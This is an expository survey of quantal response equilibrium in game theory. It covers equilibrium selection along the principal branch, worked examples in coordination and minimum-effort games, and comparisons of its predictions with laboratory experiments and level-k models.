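Every strict equilibrium is a limit of QRE as λ goes to infinity, so taking the limit is not enough to choose among them. McKelvey and Palfrey chose by starting at uniform play and following the QRE continuously as λ grows, a path called the principal branch. They proved that in generic games (all but exceptional combinations of payoffs), this path leads to exactly one Nash equilibrium.

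The argument concerns the set of all pairs (λ, p) in which p is a logit QRE at λ. For almost all payoffs, this set consists of smooth curves that never cross or end at a positive, finite λ. One curve starts at λ = 0. It cannot return there, because uniform play is the only QRE at λ = 0, so it must continue towards infinite λ, where it approaches a Nash equilibrium. Any other curve that reaches infinity must do so at both ends, which is why additional equilibria appear in pairs. *Quantal response methods for equilibrium selection in normal form games* (Zhang, 2016) extends the result from logit to any response function that is smooth enough, monotonic and cumulative.

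The branch can bend back on itself, so that λ falls for a stretch before rising again. A researcher who raises λ step by step would have to jump at the bend and could land on a different branch.

In exceptional games, the branch splits. Suppose two players each get 1 if they choose different actions and 0 otherwise. Uniform play is a QRE at every λ, but at λ = 2 two more paths branch off from it, each leading to an equilibrium in which the players choose different actions. When a game is symmetric, Zhang follows only the symmetric path, which in this example stays at uniform play.

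Several curves can also coexist over a range of λ when there is only one Nash equilibrium. In *On the smooth unfolding of bifurcations in quantal-response equilibria*, Harris, McCallum and Harre found this in games such as the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose defecting gains a player 1.05 if the other cooperates but only 0.05 if the other defects. At λ = 20 there is a QRE in which both players cooperate 7.5% of the time, and there are two more in which one cooperates 26% of the time and the other 0.2%. When one player rarely cooperates, the other loses little by cooperating, and that cooperation makes defecting more valuable to the first player. There is only one QRE below λ = 4 and above λ = 100, so checking only low and high values of λ would miss the others.

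In Selten's entry game, the branch leads to the sensible equilibrium, in which the entrant enters and the incumbent acquiesces. At low λ the entrant is more likely to stay out, because entering has an expected payoff of only 1.5 when play is uniform. As λ rises, the incumbent acquiesces more often, and at λ = 1.39 it does so two thirds of the time, which makes the entrant indifferent. At higher λ, both entry and acquiescence become more likely. The QRE that lead to the other two limits appear only near λ = 11.

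But the branch does not always avoid imperfect equilibria. Zhang studies a game in which one player can confer a benefit on another, who can fine the first player for refusing. Each action costs the player who takes it 1, so punishing never raises the punisher's payoff. If the fine is 5, the principal branch ends with the first player always contributing and the second planning to punish refusals half the time. That plan fails Selten's test for the same reason as the incumbent's plan to fight. If the fine is 4, the branch ends with no contributions and no punishment, but contributions first rise to about 70% near λ = 1.8, so the limit would poorly predict the behaviour of players with that precision.

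### Minimum effort

Extending the effort game to N players shows how the branch can choose between two strict equilibria. High effort still costs 0.4, but now it adds 1 only if all the others choose it too. If each player chooses high effort with probability p, the gain from high effort is

p^(N−1) − 0.4.

Everyone choosing high effort is a strict Nash equilibrium for any N, and so is everyone choosing low effort. The Nash conditions give no basis for choosing between the two.

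The symmetric principal branch starts at p = 0.5 and can never cross that value again. A logit player chooses high effort exactly half the time only if λ is zero or the gain is zero, and the gain at p = 0.5 is not zero. With two players it is 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, so the branch rises and stays above one half. With three players it is 0.25 − 0.4 = −0.15, so the branch falls and stays below. The probability of high effort on each branch is:

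| λ | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.533 | 0.451 |
| 2 | 0.598 | 0.372 |
| 5 | 0.936 | 0.128 |
| 10 | 0.997 | 0.018 |

With two players, the principal branch gives the only symmetric QRE until λ reaches about 6.9, when two more appear near p = 0.18. As λ rises further, one moves down towards low effort and the other moves up towards the mixed Nash equilibrium at p = 0.4. With three players, the additional pair appears near λ = 5.3, at p = 0.88. In both cases, the principal branch is already close to its limit when the additional QRE appear, and it does not connect to them.

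More generally, the branch leads to high effort if the cost is below (1/2)^(N−1), which is 1/2 for two players, 1/4 for three and 1/8 for four. This matches the intuition that coordinating on high effort is harder when effort costs more or when each person depends on more people.

The set of available effort levels also matters. Yi reports that Anderson, Goeree and Holt studied minimum-effort games with a continuous range of efforts and found a single logit equilibrium at each λ, in which effort falls with the cost of effort and the number of players. In Yi's own version, players lose the square of the distance between their effort and the group's minimum, and the unique limit is the highest effort, whatever the group's size. With a squared penalty, players lose very little by going slightly above the others, and a continuous range always lets them take a step that small. Yi concedes that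 the same result fits badly for related games based on the group's median, where subjects stayed at whatever median they started with. A theory that selects one equilibrium for each game cannot account for this dependence on the starting point.

### Two players with two actions

In 2×2 coordination games, researchers have compared the selected equilibrium with the risk-dominant one, a concept that John Harsanyi and Selten proposed in 1988. The risk-dominant equilibrium is the pure equilibrium with the larger product of the two players' losses from deviating alone. In the two-player effort game, each player would lose 0.6 by deviating from high effort and 0.4 by deviating from low effort, so high effort, the selected equilibrium, is also risk-dominant.

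Theodore Turocy's *A dynamic homotopy interpretation of the logistic quantal response equilibrium correspondence* (2005) argued that the principal branch always leads to the risk-dominant equilibrium in such games. Zhang found a mistake in the proof, and Zhang and Hofbauer's *Quantal response methods for equilibrium selection in 2×2 coordination games* (2016) showed that the claim is false in general.

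The sum of the losses also matters because it determines the branch's initial direction. At uniform play, each player's payoff gap is half the difference between that player's losses at the two equilibria. At low λ, choice probabilities change in proportion to these gaps, so the players' combined movement is towards the equilibrium with the larger sum. Zhang proves that if one equilibrium has both the larger sum and the larger product, the branch leads to it. Friedman and Mauersberger obtain the same conditions for their symmetric version of QRE, so the selection in these cases does not depend on the logit formula.

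If the two criteria disagree, either equilibrium can win. Suppose the players get these payoffs:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 9, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 0, 0 | 4, 3 |

The losses from deviating equal the payoffs on the diagonal. Equilibrium B is risk-dominant because the product of its losses, 4 × 3 = 12, exceeds A's, 9 × 1 = 9, but A has the larger sum, 10 against 7. At λ = 0.3, Row plays A with probability 0.65 and Column with probability 0.47. Row strongly prefers A and plays it more often as λ rises, which makes A more attractive to Column. At λ = 0.44, Row plays A three quarters of the time and Column is indifferent. As λ rises further, both players move toward A, so logit selects A even though B is risk-dominant.

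A simple approximation is to compare the sums of the square roots of the losses. Here the sums are 3 + 1 = 4 for A and 2 + 1.73 = 3.73 for B, which gives the right answer. Zhang and Hofbauer show that this rule is exact for the logarithmic game, a noise model that Harsanyi used in 1973. Zhang also compares logit, probit and four other kinds of noise, including the logarithmic game, and finds that the boundary between the two selections is nearly the same for all six. The players' relative stakes have a much larger effect. If one player's payoffs are much smaller than the other's, the player with more at stake effectively determines which equilibrium the branch reaches.

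### Dependence on the logit form and the starting point

The six kinds of noise in Zhang's comparison give similar answers partly because in all of them choices depend on payoff differences. The Luce power rule, under which choices depend on payoff ratios, can give a different answer. The rule needs positive payoffs, so we add 0.01 to every payoff in the last table. The power-rule branch then leads to B, while the logit branch leads to A. If we add 100 instead, the power-rule branch also leads to A, because when payoffs are large relative to their differences, their ratios depend almost entirely on those differences. The Nash equilibria and the logit branch are the same in all three versions of the game. The equilibrium reached as noise vanishes can therefore depend on the kind of noise.

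The form of the response rule matters less in symmetric games with two actions. Any monotonic rule that treats the two actions alike gives them equal probabilities only when their payoffs are equal. The argument that the branch cannot cross one half therefore applies to the power and probit rules as well as to logit.

The uniform starting point affects even these games. Suppose the experimenter in the two-player effort game provides two buttons for low effort. Logit now starts with a probability of 1/3 on high effort instead of 1/2. This is below the 0.4 at which high effort becomes worthwhile, so the branch falls towards low effort. The extra button reverses the selection without changing the payoffs or the available effort levels.

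In the processing-cost model, the branch starts at the players' default, the prior, which therefore determines the equilibrium they reach as the noise vanishes. In this game, the branch leads to high effort if the prior probability of high effort is above 0.4 and to low effort if it is below. A modeller who can justify the uniform prior can justify the selection, but one who lets the prior vary can reach either equilibrium.

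Adding an action that no rational player would use can have the same effect. Zhang proves that in symmetric two-player games, any strict symmetric equilibrium can become the selected one if the modeller adds a single suitable action that is always worse than another. In his example, the first two actions form a coordination game in which the branch leads to action 1. The numbers are a player's own payoffs, with the opponent's action across the top:

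| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| **2** | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| **3** | 0 | 2 | 6 |

Action 3 always gives a lower payoff than action 2. But at λ = 0 players choose action 3 a third of the time, and action 2 earns 7 against it. This makes action 2 the best response to uniform play, and the branch leads to action 2. Players have already moved towards action 2 by the time they stop choosing action 3.

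This is awkward for a theory of rational play, which should ignore such actions, but less so for a theory of how people come to coordinate. Zhang cites 1990 experiments by Russell Cooper and colleagues in which dominated actions influenced which equilibrium subjects reached, even though those actions were never the outcome.

With three or more actions, the best response to uniform play does not always reveal the destination. In another of Zhang's examples, the payoffs are:

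| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| **2** | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| **3** | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Action 1 is the best response whenever the opponent plays it at least half the time, which is enough to select it under many other selection theories. Action 3 is the best response to uniform play. Zhang traced the branch using the software package Gambit and found that it ended at action 2.

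## How the predictions compare with laboratory play

Researchers usually estimate λ from the same choices they want to explain, so a close match in one game is only modest evidence for the model. Fitting several games with one λ, or predicting new data with a λ estimated earlier, is a harder test.

### Estimating λ in matching pennies

In 1995 Jack Ochs published an experiment with an asymmetric matching pennies game. Row got 4 units for a match on Top and Left and 1 unit for a match on Bottom and Right, while Column got 1 unit for any mismatch. In the Nash equilibrium, Row plays Top with probability 0.5 and Column plays Right with probability 0.8. McKelvey and Palfrey fitted QRE to these data in their original paper, and Turocy (2016) reproduced their estimates in *Doing statistical game theory*.

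The standard method is maximum likelihood. If player i chose action j n_ij times, and the logit QRE gives that action probability p_ij(λ), the log-likelihood is

log L(λ) = Σ n_ij log p_ij(λ),

where the sum runs over all players and actions. The estimate is the λ that makes this sum largest, which is the λ under which the observed choices are most probable. Turocy's software follows the principal branch from λ = 0 and looks for the highest value along it. With payoffs in 1982 US cents, the results are:

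| Rounds | Top, observed | Top, QRE | Right, observed | Right, QRE | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 0.527 | 0.616 | 0.634 | 0.617 | 1.85 |
| 17–32 | 0.573 | 0.610 | 0.607 | 0.595 | 1.57 |
| 33–48 | 0.610 | 0.614 | 0.698 | 0.699 | 3.31 |
| 49–52 | 0.455 | 0.500 | 0.715 | 0.800 | infinite |

For the first 48 rounds, QRE correctly predicts the direction of both departures from Nash equilibrium. Row favours Top, and Column plays Right less than 80% of the time. In rounds 33 to 48, the fit is almost exact.

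The good fit in those rounds depends on the two players having similar precisions, which they did not have at the start. If we divide each player's log odds by the payoff gap that player faced, Row's λ is 0.47 in the first block, 1.09 in the second and 3.15 in the third. Column's is 9.1, 2.7 and 3.4. (The 9.1 is a rough figure, because Column's two actions differed by only 0.06 of a cent.)

In the last four rounds, Top had the higher expected payoff for Row and Left for Column, given how the other side was playing, yet both chose their other action more often. No regular QRE allows this. The estimate of λ is infinite for these rounds only because the Nash end of the path is the point on it that fits best, not because the subjects had reached the Nash equilibrium. Turocy's second method, which takes the observed frequencies as the players' beliefs, gives λ = 0 for the same rounds.

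The second method is much faster, but it tends to understate λ in small samples. Turocy simulated 100 experiments of 50 plays each with a true λ of 1.5. The estimates averaged 1.50 with the first method and 1.35 with the second, with a standard deviation of about 0.78 for both. Single estimates ranged from 0 to more than 5, so some of the variation in estimated λ between small experiments is sampling error.

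### When players dislike risk

In the matching pennies game with a prize of 10, subjects favoured Top and played Right significantly less than 90% of the time. Goeree and colleagues fitted one λ to this game and the version with a prize of 10/9. The resulting QRE differs from Nash equilibrium in the same directions as the data but does not match the observed frequencies exactly.

Another of the games that Goeree, Holt and Palfrey studied in their 2003 paper on matching pennies was harder to explain:

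| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 200, 160 | 160, 10 |
| **Bottom** | 370, 200 | 10, 370 |

In the Nash equilibrium, Row plays Top with probability 0.53 and Column plays Left with probability 0.47. If players care only about expected money, no regular QRE has Column playing Left more than half the time. Column would favour Left only if Row played Top more than 53% of the time. But if Column favours Left, Bottom is better for Row, so Row plays Top less than half the time.

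According to Haile and colleagues, the 2003 paper rejected QRE with i.i.d. disturbances but could fit the data after adding a parameter for risk aversion. For this game, the estimated utility of a payoff x is proportional to x^0.56, and λ is 6.67 when utility is scaled from 0 for the lowest payoff to 1 for the highest. In the QRE with these values, Row plays Top with probability 0.47 and Column plays Left with probability 0.65. Left is the safe choice for Column because it always gives at least 160, while Right gives either 10 or 370. Risk aversion therefore makes Column more likely to play Left, which gives Row more reason to play Bottom for a chance at 370.

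Risk aversion is a plausible addition, since people show it in decisions that involve no opponent. But it adds a second free parameter, which is hard to measure in a small sample. When Turocy simulated experiments of 100 plays with a true risk aversion of 0.44 (1 minus the exponent 0.56), the estimates of risk aversion averaged 0.55 with both methods.

### Volunteers in large groups

In the volunteer's dilemma, everyone in a group benefits if at least one member pays a cost. Suppose each of N people gets 0.8 if someone volunteers and nothing otherwise, and volunteering costs 0.2. If everyone else volunteers with probability p, a person's expected gain from volunteering is

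0.8(1 − p)^(N−1) − 0.2.

In the symmetric Nash equilibrium this gain is zero, so (1 − p)^(N−1) = 1/4. The probability that nobody volunteers is then (1/4)^(N/(N−1)), which rises with N. Each person volunteers less often in a larger group, and this more than cancels the effect of having more potential volunteers.

In a QRE, the gain from volunteering can never fall below −0.2, so the probability of volunteering can never fall below 1/(1 + e^(0.2λ)). In a large enough group, somebody is therefore almost certain to volunteer. Goeree and colleagues put this minimum at about 0.1 for the λ estimated from an experiment by Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), which corresponds to a λ of about 11. At λ = 11 the predictions are:

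| Group size | Volunteer rate, Nash | Nobody volunteers, Nash | Volunteer rate, QRE | Nobody volunteers, QRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.063 | 0.67 | 0.109 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.50 | 0.125 |
| 6 | 0.24 | 0.189 | 0.31 | 0.110 |
| 9 | 0.16 | 0.210 | 0.24 | 0.089 |
| 12 | 0.12 | 0.220 | 0.20 | 0.072 |

In the experiment, rounds without a volunteer became steadily less frequent as groups grew from 3 to 12 people. This contradicts the Nash prediction and agrees with QRE. Volunteer rates also lay between the Nash prediction and one half, as QRE requires, at all four group sizes where the Nash prediction differs from one half.

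However, the result for large groups does not depend on mistakes being rarer when they cost more. If each person volunteered by accident at least 10% of the time, whatever the payoffs, a large group would also almost always have a volunteer. The subjects also differed from one another more than identical players making random errors would. The variance in how often individuals volunteered was about ten times what we would expect if everyone had volunteered with the same probability. Goeree, Holt and Smith could account for this variance with a model that adds two parameters for differences between people.

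### Predicting prices with an earlier λ

The pricing game in which firms gain by undercutting each other comes from an experiment by Monica Capra and colleagues (2002). The firm with the higher price had to match its rival's price, and sold 0.8 units in one treatment and 0.2 in the other. The Nash price is 60 in both.

Subjects played ten rounds, with a random opponent each time. To predict the results, the researchers used λ = 0.12, which they had estimated from an earlier experiment with a different game, the traveller's dilemma, and subjects from the same pool. The averages Goeree and colleagues report are:

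| Share sold by the high-price firm | Nash price | QRE average | Observed average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 60 | 128 | 121 |
| 0.2 | 60 | 78 | 69 |

QRE overestimates both averages by less than 10. It predicts a difference of 50 between the treatments, close to the observed difference of 52. Neither Nash equilibrium nor purely random pricing predicts any difference.

The difference arises because overpricing is much less costly in the first treatment. Suppose a firm expects its rival to charge 100. Charging 99 earns 99, and charging any price above 100 earns 80 in the first treatment but only 20 in the second. At λ = 0.12 the firm is about 10 times as likely to charge 99 as 101 in the first treatment, and about 13,000 times as likely in the second. Because there are 60 whole-number prices above 100, up to the maximum of 160, the firm in the first treatment is about six times as likely to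 charge more than 100 as to charge exactly 99.

This is stronger evidence than a fitted curve because the researchers did not adjust λ to the prices they were explaining. However, it is evidence about players with some experience. In the second treatment, the average price started at 88 and fell over the rounds, and level-k models predict the first-round prices reasonably well.

### Backward induction with mistakes

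The centipede game tests QRE when two players move in turn. At each move, a player can take the larger of two amounts, which ends the game, or pass, which doubles both amounts but offers the larger one to the opponent. In the four-move version that McKelvey and Palfrey ran in 1992, player 1 could take 40 cents at the first move and leave 10 cents for player 2. If everyone passed, player 1 received $6.40 and player 2 received $1.60.

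At the last move, player 2 gets $3.20 from taking and $1.60 from passing, so a best-responding player 2 takes. Player 1, expecting this, takes at the third move, and the same reasoning applies at each earlier move. In every Nash equilibrium player 1 takes at the first move, but only 7% of subjects did.

In ordinary QRE, a player chooses one plan for the whole game, with one disturbance per plan. McKelvey and Palfrey introduced agent QRE in *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games*. In this version, a player makes a separate noisy choice at every decision point, allowing for opponents' mistakes and their own later mistakes. We find the equilibrium in a game like this one by starting at the last move and working backwards.

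Goeree and colleagues do this with the Luce power rule, in which choice probabilities depend on payoff ratios, and estimate its precision at 1.16. At the fourth move, taking gives twice as much as passing, so the odds of taking are 2^1.16 to 1 and its probability is 0.69. At the third move, player 1 gets 160 cents from taking. Passing gives 80 cents if player 2 then takes and 640 if player 2 passes, so it is worth 0.69 × 80 + 0.31 × 640 ≈ 253 cents on average. Repeating the calculation gives the earlier moves:

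| Move | Payoff from taking | Expected payoff from passing | Take rate, fitted | Take rate, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (player 2) | 320 | 160 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| 3 (player 1) | 160 | 253 | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| 2 (player 2) | 80 | 185 | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| 1 (player 1) | 40 | 164 | 0.16 | 0.07 |

Agent QRE reproduces the main pattern in centipede game experiments, in which few players take early and most take late. Passing early is the better choice in this equilibrium because the opponent will probably pass too. McKelvey and Palfrey had explained early passing by altruism, but agent QRE can account for it without assuming that players are altruistic.

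But no choice of λ lets the model match play at both the third and last moves. If player 2 takes 75% of the time at the last move, as subjects did, passing at the third move is worth 220 cents on average to player 1. Taking is worth only 160 cents, yet 64% took. No regular agent QRE with risk-neutral players can produce this, because in such an equilibrium the worse action is always less likely. Strong risk aversion could explain it, since a player whose utility is the logarithm of the payoff would prefer the certain 160 cents.

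McKelvey and Palfrey also ran a six-move version. Its last four moves are the four-move game with every payoff multiplied by four, so the Luce rule predicts the same take rates. The observed rates were 0.21, 0.53, 0.73 and 0.85, each higher than at the corresponding move of the four-move game. Under logit with a fixed λ, a player who takes 75% of the time at the last move of the four-move game would take 99% of the time at the last move of the six-move game. Subjects responded to the higher stakes, but much less than this. Parco, Rapoport and Stein (2002) also found more taking when potential payoffs ran into thousands of dollars, though far from all players took immediately.

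As λ goes to infinity, limits of agent QRE are sequential equilibria. These are Nash equilibria in which every player's plan remains optimal at every decision point, including points players never reach, given suitable beliefs about earlier moves. Agent QRE gives every move a positive probability, so Bayes' rule determines these beliefs. In other theories, the analyst often has to assume what players would believe after a move that has zero probability in equilibrium.

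In signalling games, one player's move can reveal private information to another. McKelvey and Palfrey report that the equilibrium selected by logit agent QRE predicted patterns in two sets of signalling experiments, even where that equilibrium conflicted with the intuitive criterion, a standard rule for discarding equilibria that rest on implausible beliefs. Agent QRE can give different predictions for two versions of a game that standard theory treats as equivalent, and some of these differences matched findings by Schotter and colleagues (1994).

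### Does λ stay the same?

Russell Cooper and colleagues (1996) ran a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which QRE can match any cooperation rate below one half. Each player received 8 if both cooperated and 3.5 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector received 10 and the cooperator 0. With these payoffs, QRE predicts 45% cooperation at λ = 0.07 and 5% at λ = 0.86. The observed rate was 20% to 25% in the second half of the experiment, and QRE predicts 22% at λ = 0.4.

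Goeree and colleagues apply the same λ of 0.4 to two other experiments. In a prisoner's dilemma that Andreoni and Miller ran in 1993, it predicts 16% cooperation, and subjects cooperated 10% to 20% of the time in most rounds. The other experiment is a battle of the sexes that Cooper and colleagues studied in 1989. The two players earn something only if they choose different actions, and the same action pays more for both. In the symmetric Nash equilibrium, players choose the less profitable action 25% of the time. QRE with λ = 0.4 predicts 39%, and subjects chose it 37% of the time. Goeree and colleagues caution that in general there is no reason to expect a λ from one experiment to work in another with different subjects and payment rules.

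The estimated value of λ, the parameter that measures how strongly choices respond to payoff differences, often differs between games. With payoffs in 1982 cents, McKelvey and Palfrey's original estimates include 1.6 to 3.3 for the first 48 rounds of Ochs's game, about 1.3 for a zero-sum game that Barry O'Neill studied and about 0.25 for one studied by Rapoport and Boebel. Part of the difference may reflect the stakes. The gap between the highest and lowest payoffs was about 1.1 cents in Ochs's game, 9.1 in O'Neill's and 11.4 in Rapoport and Boebel's. But the estimates for O'Neill's game and Rapoport and Boebel's differ by a factor of about five, even though the stakes were similar.

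Haile and colleagues note that most studies with several treatments estimate a new λ for each one, and that several find that λ changes as players gain experience. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2002) formally tested a fixed distribution of disturbances and rejected it. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004) found that a fixed distribution predicted poorly across the games they analysed, and suggested that the right distribution varies with the size of the payoffs. However, a single λ explained how behaviour changed across treatments of the traveller's dilemma.

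Measuring λ relative to the range of payoffs may make it more stable. *Non-Parametric Identification and Testing of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Hoelzemann, Webb and Xie, 2024) estimates λ at 7.5 for a matching pennies experiment when utility runs from 0 to 1, close to the 6.67 from the 2003 experiment on the same scale. If this held generally, people would make mistakes about as often when all payoffs doubled, contrary to what logit with a fixed λ per dollar predicts.

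### Comparing choices across games

A changing λ could mean that logit is the wrong rule rather than that QRE is wrong. Haile and colleagues therefore proposed a test that works for any distribution of disturbances, as long as the distribution stays the same from one game to the next. It compares two games with the same actions but different payoffs:

1. Calculate each action's expected payoff in both games from the way the opponents actually played.
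2. Rank the actions by how much their expected payoff rose from the first game to the second, with the largest increase first.
3. Add up the choice probabilities in that order. Under QRE, the top action must be at least as likely in the second game as in the first, the top two together must be at least as likely, and so on down the list.

These running totals, called rank-cumulative probabilities, cannot fall from the first game to the second, because the payoff of every action near the top of the list has risen relative to that of every action below it. Any draw of the disturbances that led the player to choose one of the top actions in the first game therefore still leads to one of them in the second.

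Data from Melo and colleagues show how the test can fail. They ran four card-matching games with 96 students, each game with three actions per player. The only difference between their first and fourth games was that Row's payoff when both players chose action 1 rose from 10 to 20. Row's expected payoffs, calculated from Column's observed choices, and Row's own choices were:

| Row's action | Expected payoff, game 1 | Expected payoff, game 4 | Frequency, game 1 | Frequency, game 4 |
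|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.2 | 17.8 | 0.273 | 0.473 |
| 2 | 16.5 | 19.7 | 0.349 | 0.220 |
| Joker | 17.3 | 17.3 | 0.378 | 0.307 |

Action 2's expected payoff rose the most, because Column chose action 1 much more often in game 4 and Row earns 30 by playing action 2 against action 1. QRE therefore requires Row to choose action 2 more often, but its frequency fell from 35% to 22%. Row players moved to action 1, whose payoff had visibly risen in the table. QRE explains why players respond to their own payoffs in simple matching pennies, but these players responded to them more strongly than their opponents' behaviour justified.

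Melo and colleagues' own test uses cyclic monotonicity, which also compares more than two games at once. For two games it requires

Σ (u_j′ − u_j)(p_j′ − p_j) ≥ 0,

where u_j and p_j are action j's expected payoff and probability in one game, and u_j′ and p_j′ are the same quantities in the other. The sum for Row in the table is about −0.09, so this pair of games violates the condition. Longer cycles add further conditions, and the four games give 40 in all for the two players. With all subjects pooled, the test statistic was 68.2, against a critical value of 30.0 at the 5% level. Every violation that contributed to it came from Row players, whose payoffs changed between games, and none from Column players, whose payoffs did not. Allowing for risk aversion made no difference to these results.

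Pooling subjects' data is part of the problem, because if people respond noisily with different precisions, their average behaviour may not resemble that of any single quantal responder. Melo and colleagues tested each subject separately, using the subject's own play in the other role to measure beliefs, and rejected QRE for 29 of the 96 subjects. This tests one person's noisy response rather than equilibrium, because it does not check whether the opponents were also responding to that person.

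Hoelzemann and colleagues had each participant play 200 matching pennies games in a fixed role, with one of each player's payoffs varying between 10 and 48. Under conventional assumptions, including risk neutrality and logit errors, their test rejected noisy best response for about 70% of participants. When the researchers estimated flexible utility functions and error distributions, that share fell to 30%. The flexible model also predicted choices better in data not used to fit it, so the improvement was not just overfitting.

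The estimated errors were very small or very large more often than logit implies. Participants also tended to choose whichever action appeared at the top of the screen. This bias can lead a player to choose the worse of two actions more than half the time when the payoff gap is small, which regular QRE rules out. Simulations by Hoelzemann and colleagues also suggest caution about earlier rejections of QRE. When they generated 2,000 decisions per role from a true QRE with risk-averse players, a test that assumed risk neutrality wrongly rejected QRE in at least 94% of samples.

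### A close fit and a failure

Goeree and García-Pola tested QRE in 13 games with three actions per player. They rejected its predictions about choices in most of the games and its predictions about beliefs in all of them. Two of the games show how much the result can vary within one study. Both are symmetric, and the numbers are a player's own payoffs, with the opponent's action across the top. In the first game, the only Nash equilibrium has both players choose R:

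| | R | B | Y | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **R** | 10 | 120 | 10 | 0.07 |
| **B** | 10 | 100 | 240 | 0.71 |
| **Y** | 10 | 110 | 120 | 0.22 |

Subjects chose R only 7% of the time. Given how subjects played, the expected payoffs were 124.5 for B, 105.2 for Y and 88.1 for R. A logit QRE with λ of about 0.06 reproduces the frequencies of all three choices almost exactly.

In the second game, no regular QRE can come close:

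| | R | B | Y | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **R** | 100 | 80 | 10 | 0.06 |
| **B** | 100 | 100 | 20 | 0.88 |
| **Y** | 80 | 100 | 40 | 0.06 |

B cannot be the most likely action in a regular QRE. If it were, Y would have a higher expected payoff than R, so Y would be more likely than R. But Y earns more than B whenever the opponent plays Y more often than R, so Y would also be more likely than B, which contradicts the assumption. Both players choosing B is a Nash equilibrium, so this is an unusual case where a Nash equilibrium comes much closer to the data than any regular QRE.

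Goeree and García-Pola also asked subjects what they expected others to do. On average, subjects in the second game expected R 25% of the time, B 52% and Y 23%. B is the best response to these beliefs, so Goeree and García-Pola conclude that the assumption of correct beliefs is at fault. But given these beliefs, the expected payoff from B is only 0.4 higher than from Y, and a logit player with the λ from the first game would choose the two almost equally often. The average reported beliefs alone therefore do not explain why 88% of choices were B. An explanation would also need players to respond more strongly to payoff differences, or beliefs to differ from person to person.

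## Models that drop mutually consistent beliefs

In level-k models, people in the same game hold different beliefs, and most of those beliefs are wrong. These models drop QRE's assumption of correct beliefs but keep the best-response assumption that QRE relaxes. Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson, and separately Rosemarie Nagel, developed them in the mid-1990s.

### Level-k and cognitive hierarchy

Level-0 players choose uniformly at random, and each higher level best responds to the one below. The chain therefore starts from level 1's uniform beliefs, which treat all of the opponents' actions as equally likely because the player has no idea what they will do. The uniform prior in the processing-cost model instead describes how a player would act without thinking, whereas a level-1 player has thought hard about what to do but not about what the opponent is thinking.

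In the matching pennies game with a prize of 10, level-1 Row plays Top, while level-1 Column is indifferent and, by the usual convention, chooses evenly. At level 2, Row plays Top and Column plays Right. Row switches to Bottom at level 3, Column switches to Left at level 4, and Row returns to Top at level 5. Level 6 repeats level 2, so the choices cycle and more reasoning never brings the players to the Nash equilibrium.

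Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong smoothed this out in 2004 with the cognitive hierarchy model. Its players expect to face a mixture of all lower levels, in the correct relative proportions, and the levels follow a Poisson distribution with mean τ. If τ is 1.5, 22% of players are level 0 and 33% are level 1. Every Row above level 0 then plays Top, because lower-level Columns never play Right more than 72% of the time, and they would have to play it 90% of the time for Row to prefer Bottom. Every Column above level 1 plays Right. Across all levels, the probability of Top is 0.89 and that of Right is 0.72.

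The logit QRE at λ = 1 has probabilities of 0.89 and 0.69. The two models rest on opposite assumptions, but it would take a large experiment to tell them apart in this game.

Level-k also has a free-parameter problem. Goeree and García-Pola give an example in which two players each choose A or B and earn nothing if they match. If they differ, the player who chose A gets 2 and the other gets 1. Level 1 chooses A and level 2 chooses B, so a researcher who can pick any distribution of levels can fit any frequency of A. With Poisson levels, the frequency must lie between 1/2 and 5/8. Regular QRE allows anything from 1/2 to 2/3.

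### First-round prices and repeated noisy responses

Level-k does well in the pricing experiment in which firms gain by undercutting each other. In the more competitive treatment, the firm with the higher price sold only 0.2 units. Suppose a firm thinks its rival is equally likely to charge anything from 60 to 160. If the firm raises its own price p by one cent, it gains a cent when the rival's price is higher, which has probability (160 − p)/100. It loses about 0.8p if the increase takes it just past its rival, which has probability 1/100. The expected gain and loss are equal when 160 − p = 0.8p, so a level-1 firm charges about 89. A level-2 firm undercuts that by a cent and charges 88, and a level-3 firm charges 87.

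First-round prices averaged about 88, very close to the level-k prediction. But prices then fell, which level-k does not naturally explain. Each extra level lowers the price by only one cent, so a firm would need to be around level 21 to charge 69, the average reported for this treatment. In *Learning and Noisy Equilibrium Behavior in an Experimental Study* (Capra, Goeree and colleagues, 2002), a naive learning model predicted how average prices moved over time, and the logit equilibrium predicted where they ended up.

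Level-k is connected to QRE if each level responds noisily, as Goeree and colleagues point out in their primer. In the treatment where the high-price firm sold 0.8 units, with the same λ of 0.12 as before, uniform beliefs put the rival's average price at 110. The noisy response to those beliefs averages about 126, the noisy response to that response averages 129, and after a few more steps the average settles at 128, which is the QRE. As with learning, if the process settles, it has to settle at a QRE.

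The same procedure need not settle. In the competitive treatment, the average price is about 93 at the first step and 77 at the second, falls below 70 at the third, and is back above 80 by the fifth. Once a firm expects its rival to charge close to 60, most higher prices earn about the same, and there are so many of them that a noisy firm often picks one. The QRE average of 78 lies in the middle of these swings. Subjects' actual prices fell over the rounds, so they probably weren't reasoning this way from one round to the next.

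### Truncated QRE

Rogers and colleagues connected the two approaches more formally. In their truncated QRE, players differ in precision, and each believes that no opponent's precision exceeds some limit, which is higher for more precise players. Below that limit, players correctly judge how common each level of precision is.

To obtain cognitive hierarchy, let precision take only the values 0, γ, 2γ, 3γ and so on, and let each player recognise only the types below their own. The type with precision 0 chooses at random, and each higher type responds noisily to the mixture of types below it. As γ goes to infinity, every type except the lowest plays a best response to its beliefs. If the types have Poisson frequencies, the overall choice probabilities then approach those of cognitive hierarchy in almost all games. Removing the limits on which types players recognise, instead of increasing γ,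 restores correct beliefs about the other players' precisions.

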